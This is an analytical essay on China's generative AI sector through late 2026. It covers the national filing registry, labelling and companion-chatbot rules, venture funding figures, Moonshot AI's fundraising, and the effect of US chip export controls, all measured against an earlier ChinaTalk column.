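The Interim Measures are still in use. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice of 20 November, reported that 1,245 generative AI services had completed the national filing by the end of October 2026, and another 955 apps and functions had completed the local registration. Cui reported 64 filed services in December 2023 and 302 a year later, and MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reported 748 by the end of 2025. Filing is no longer limited to a few large companies. However, the totals leave out services that applied without success, so they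 don't measure how hard it is to pass.

Labelling is the largest addition for ordinary services. Regulators issued voluntary guidelines in August 2023 and a draft regulation in September 2024. The Cyberspace Administration of China and three other bodies issued the final rules, *Methods for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), on 7 March 2025, and they took effect that September. The draft required a visible label, such as the words "AI-generated" on an image, and a hidden one that software can detect, for example in the file's metadata. It also required platforms to check the content they distribute and add missing labels.

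Enforcement became stricter in 2026, mainly because of these labels, according to China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026). Mills (2026), in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*, reports that the CAC punished two apps, Jianying and Jimeng AI, for labelling violations. Mills also reports that in September 2026 the CAC published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, first issued in 2024, and extended it to AI agents and open-source models. Mills writes for a small news site, so the details need to be confirmed against the official text.

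China has also begun to regulate AI companions, chatbots designed to behave like a friend or partner. The CAC and four other bodies adopted rules for them on 10 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, and the rules took effect on 15 July. The privacy association IAPP links the rules to worries about emotional dependence and manipulation, particularly among children and older people, on which the 2023 rules offered little guidance. Raven Gao, a founder of PixAI, had raised a similar worry in an interview with Liao in December 2024.

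The companion rules are more precise than Article 17 about when a company must act. It has to complete a safety assessment and report to the provincial regulator before launch, and again when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. One of the 133 services that completed the national filing in September and October 2026 offered human-like interaction.

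## Investment and chip supply: testing the account against the figures

A Chinese company that has completed its filings still has to pay for its chatbot and find enough chips to run it. Liao's ChinaTalk column covers funding in two sentences and hardly mentions chips.

### The HongShan figures

Liao wrote that venture funding "dried up" after Beijing's crackdown on technology companies. As evidence, she cited figures from the data company PitchBook for HongShan, the investment firm formerly known as Sequoia Capital China. HongShan put about $31 billion into 354 companies in 2021 and $4.17 billion into 86 companies in 2023. The amount invested fell by about 87% and the number of companies by about 76%.

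The sums may be the full size of the funding rounds HongShan joined, although the column's verbs, "funneled" and "deployed", suggest that the money was HongShan's own. If HongShan contributes $20 million to a $200 million round, a database that adds up whole rounds will count $200 million. In *Where Capital Is Flowing in China's AI Market*, the PitchBook analysts Tng and George (2026) give only whole rounds in their table of the largest deals, with no breakdown by investor. The $31 billion is also a third more than all venture investors put into Chinese AI companies in 2021. HongShan backs companies in other industries too, so this comparison isn't conclusive, but the sums seem more likely to be totals for whole rounds.

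If that is right, the column overstates HongShan's own spending in both years. The 87% fall would also partly reflect smaller rounds, since the average per company dropped from about $88 million to $48 million. The fall in the number of companies is more reliable, because each company counts once, whatever HongShan's share of the round.

### Investment in AI since 2021

The HongShan figures cover all industries. For AI companies alone, Tng and George recorded the following venture investment in China:

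| Year | Money invested | Deals |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $16.5 billion | 958 |
| 2021 | $23.3 billion | 1,408 |
| 2022 | $12.1 billion | 1,170 |
| 2023 | $7.8 billion | 1,019 |
| 2024 | $11.0 billion | 917 |
| 2025 | $10.5 billion | 1,013 |
| 2026, to 12 April | $9.1 billion | 286 |

AI investment fell by two thirds between 2021 and 2023, so Liao was right that money had become scarce. She compared the best year with the worst, although 2023 was the latest full year of data available when she wrote.

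The timing fits her explanation less well. The crackdown began in late 2020, but AI investment rose by about 40% in 2021 and fell only in 2022. But Beijing extended the crackdown to more industries during 2021, and investors may have taken time to react. Tng and George also point to slower growth in China, tighter money worldwide and geopolitical tension. Investors were also finding it harder to cash out of earlier investments. The value of Chinese AI companies that listed or were sold fell from $75.1 billion in 2021 to $15.3 billion in 2022, although one listing, by the video app Kuaishou, probably accounts for most of the 2021 total.

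By mid-April 2026, investors had put in almost as much that year as in all of 2025. But four deals made up about 45% of that money, and the largest was a $2 billion round for Rokid, which makes augmented-reality devices. Early-stage investment fell from $10.4 billion in 2021 to $3.3 billion in 2025. Liao's description still applied to founders seeking a first large investment in 2025, even as a few established companies were raising more than ever.

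### Moonshot AI

Moonshot AI, the Beijing startup that makes the Kimi chatbot, is one of those companies. Yang Zhilin founded it in early 2023, in the middle of the funding slump. The table draws on Sacra's *Moonshot AI*, a profile written for investors. Its entry for the January 2026 round comes from Tng and George, and its information on the May investors comes from China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026).

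| Date | Money raised | Valuation | Known investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | $1 billion | $2.5 billion | Alibaba |
| Mid-2024 | $300 million | About $3.3 billion | |
| December 2025 | $500 million | $4.3 billion | IDG Capital, Alibaba, Tencent |
| January 2026 | $700 million | $10 billion | |
| May 2026 | $2 billion | $20 billion | Meituan, China Mobile, CPE |
| July 2026 | $3.5 billion | $35 billion | |
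| October 2026 | | About $50 billion | |

These dates and prices are less exact than they look, because most come from unnamed people close to the deals. On 8 June, Bloomberg's *China's Moonshot AI Seeks $30 Billion Value in New Funding Talks* (2026) still described the $20 billion round as about to close. *China's Moonshot AI accelerates fundraising push ahead of planned IPO* (Jiang, 2026) cites a source who put the July valuation at $30 billion, while *Moonshot chases $50bn valuation with a double raise* (Dina, 2026) puts it at $31.5 billion. Dina's figure may describe the same deal as Sacra's, since $31.5 billion before the investment plus $3.5 billion of new money makes $35 billion.

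A valuation is the price of the new shares applied to the whole company, not the cash raised. In July, investors paid $3.5 billion for about a tenth of Moonshot. The October investors bought in at a valuation of about $50 billion, roughly 50 times the company's annual revenue as estimated from August sales.

Moonshot's value rose even though it had lost much of its audience at home. Monthly users of its chatbot, Kimi, fell from more than 20 million to about 9 million by the end of 2025, as its rival DeepSeek drew many of them away. Moonshot made up for this by selling to programmers and foreign customers, and its overseas revenue overtook its Chinese revenue in February 2026, according to Sacra.

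When Liao's column appeared in December 2024, Moonshot's latest valuation was about $3.3 billion, so she could not have described this recovery. Moonshot's success abroad also complicates her claim that a Chinese label deters foreign customers. It may have succeeded there partly because it publishes its models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. American companies such as Together AI can therefore run Kimi on their own servers, so a customer doesn't have to send data to Beijing.

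### Who supplies the money

Chinese companies and state-linked funds now play a larger part in funding AI. Meituan, a delivery company, led Moonshot's $20 billion round, and the state-owned phone operator China Mobile joined it. Tng and George found that government-linked investors took part in fewer than ten Chinese AI deals a year before 2018 and in more than 140 in 2025.

Deals with at least one foreign investor reached a high of about 9% to 10% of the money invested in Chinese AI between 2018 and 2021. Their share fell to 3.7% in 2023 and recovered to 7.1% in 2025. It jumped to 21.6% in the first months of 2026, but a few very large rounds could move the total over such a short period.

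American funds pulled back, but by this measure they had never supplied most of the money. The measure may undercount American money, because a fund run from China could count as domestic even if its backers were American. Not all American investors have left, as Benchmark's stake in Manus showed in 2025.

Investors also need a way to sell their shares. New York, where Liao's early readers bought Chinese technology stocks, no longer offers an easy one. The self-driving company WeRide listed there in October 2024 but raised only $120 million. Much of the listing business has moved to Hong Kong, where four Chinese AI and chip companies listed within eight days in January 2026 and raised a combined $2.4 billion.

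Moonshot hopes to follow them in early 2027, according to *Moonshot AI reaches valuation of $50 billion and targets IPO* (Kitson, 2026). To prepare, it has been closing its Cayman Islands holding company and moving investors' stakes into its main Chinese company. China Money Network attributes the change to regulators' conditions for the listing. The founders Liao covered had moved their companies' legal homes in the opposite direction, out of China, to reassure American customers.

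### How export controls reach a startup

Developers train and run AI models on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. Training a large model takes thousands of GPUs working together, and answering users' questions takes additional ones. The American company Nvidia makes most of the best GPUs.

In October 2022 the US government restricted sales to China of chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of their connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower connections and could legally be sold there. According to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, Nvidia could turn a finished A100 into an A800 by blowing tiny fuses on the chip. American officials realised within about two months that the rules were not working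 as intended, but they did not ban the A800 and H800 until October 2023, which gave Chinese companies a year to stock up.

The restrictions worried investors even while the slower chips were on sale. In 2023 Jui Tan of BlueRun Ventures China told Shen, in *US chip curbs are scaring venture capital firms from Chinese AI start-ups*, that an investor might pay for a team and a product, then "maybe halfway realise that you don't have enough computational power". Tan's firm planned to put more than half of an $817 million fund into AI startups, so he had some reason to portray competitors as too cautious. The restrictions cannot explain the whole slump, because AI investment roughly halved in 2022 and they came only in the last months of that year.

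None of the articles known to be Liao's is about AI chips, and the only American trade restriction in her column is the blacklisting of Huawei in 2019.

By June 2024 the shortage was affecting users. *China's AI companies are reportedly rationing the use of their services* (Lim, 2024), citing The Information, reported that Moonshot had warned users that Kimi might run short of computing power at busy times, while Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance made corporate customers with heavy computing needs wait. Moonshot had raised $1 billion four months earlier, so lack of cash was probably not the main problem. Popularity also contributed, since an app with few users would not have needed rationing.

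### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies could still rent Nvidia chips in other countries' data centres without importing any. When American officials tightened chip export rules in October 2023, they asked for comments on whether to restrict cloud companies that sold computing power to Chinese firms, according to *What to Know About U.S. Curbs on AI Chip Exports to China* (Henshall, 2023).

A rule followed three years later, on 19 November 2026. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that supplies "significant" computing power to a company with its headquarters, or its parent's headquarters, in China. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the details:

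- The limit applies to the combined power of a data centre's chips used for such customers, and linked data centres count together. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) puts it at roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips.
- Data centres that already supply more than this must obtain a licence within 90 days, by mid-February 2027, to continue.
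- Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned customers.

Registering a company in Delaware or the Cayman Islands will not avoid the rule if its headquarters are in Beijing.

Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot had already cancelled a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia. Its rival Z.AI planned to release a new flagship model in November but missed the date, and the rule could delay the release until 2027.

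These forecasts come from unnamed people, and Moonshot's assumes a complete loss of access, which licences might prevent. Z.AI's delay began before the rule. One source blamed it partly on American companies' defences against distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Distillation has helped Chinese companies build competitive models cheaply, so blocking it would hurt even companies with plenty of chips.

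### Do the controls work?

Despite four years of controls, the best Chinese models are only a few months behind the best publicly available American ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap for models with downloadable weights. For each model, he found the first day on which a public closed model had scored as high on a combined index of tests. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026 and 93 days behind on 3 December. DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind at its release in January 2025.

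American companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the real gap could be larger. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the gap between open and closed models in general at about four months, based on other tests.

By Raschka's method, the gap grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. If Moonshot were the only company releasing such models, and each release left it 64 days behind, the gap would reach about eight months before the next release on its usual schedule, or 14 months if releases were a year apart. Competitors' models would probably keep China's overall gap smaller, but the rule affects them too.

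Some analysts expected the controls to encourage Chinese substitutes. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis predicted in 2023 that they would help China's chip industry, because they banned more chips but left ways to buy the machines for making them. Huawei's founder told Xi Jinping in February 2025 that his worries about chip production had eased, and that he was leading a network of more than 2,000 companies that aimed to be over 70% self-sufficient by 2028. He was speaking to the country's leader about his own project, so the target is weak evidence of what his factories can do.

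Venture investment only partly supports this view. Investment in Chinese AI chip companies fell from $2.3 billion in 2021 to $0.8 billion in 2024, then recovered to $1.6 billion in 2025. However, these figures exclude Huawei's own spending, and Huawei matters more than any startup.

Better software has been the more convincing substitute so far. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s and designed many of its methods to cope with their slow connections. But American developers can copy such methods and use them on far more chips. CSIS concluded that export controls can "at best slow and disrupt" China's efforts. That seems right, although the small gap in late 2026 doesn't show that Chinese companies can manage without American chips. They have had H800s, stockpiles or rented computing power throughout, and the November rule is the first serious attempt to stop the renting.
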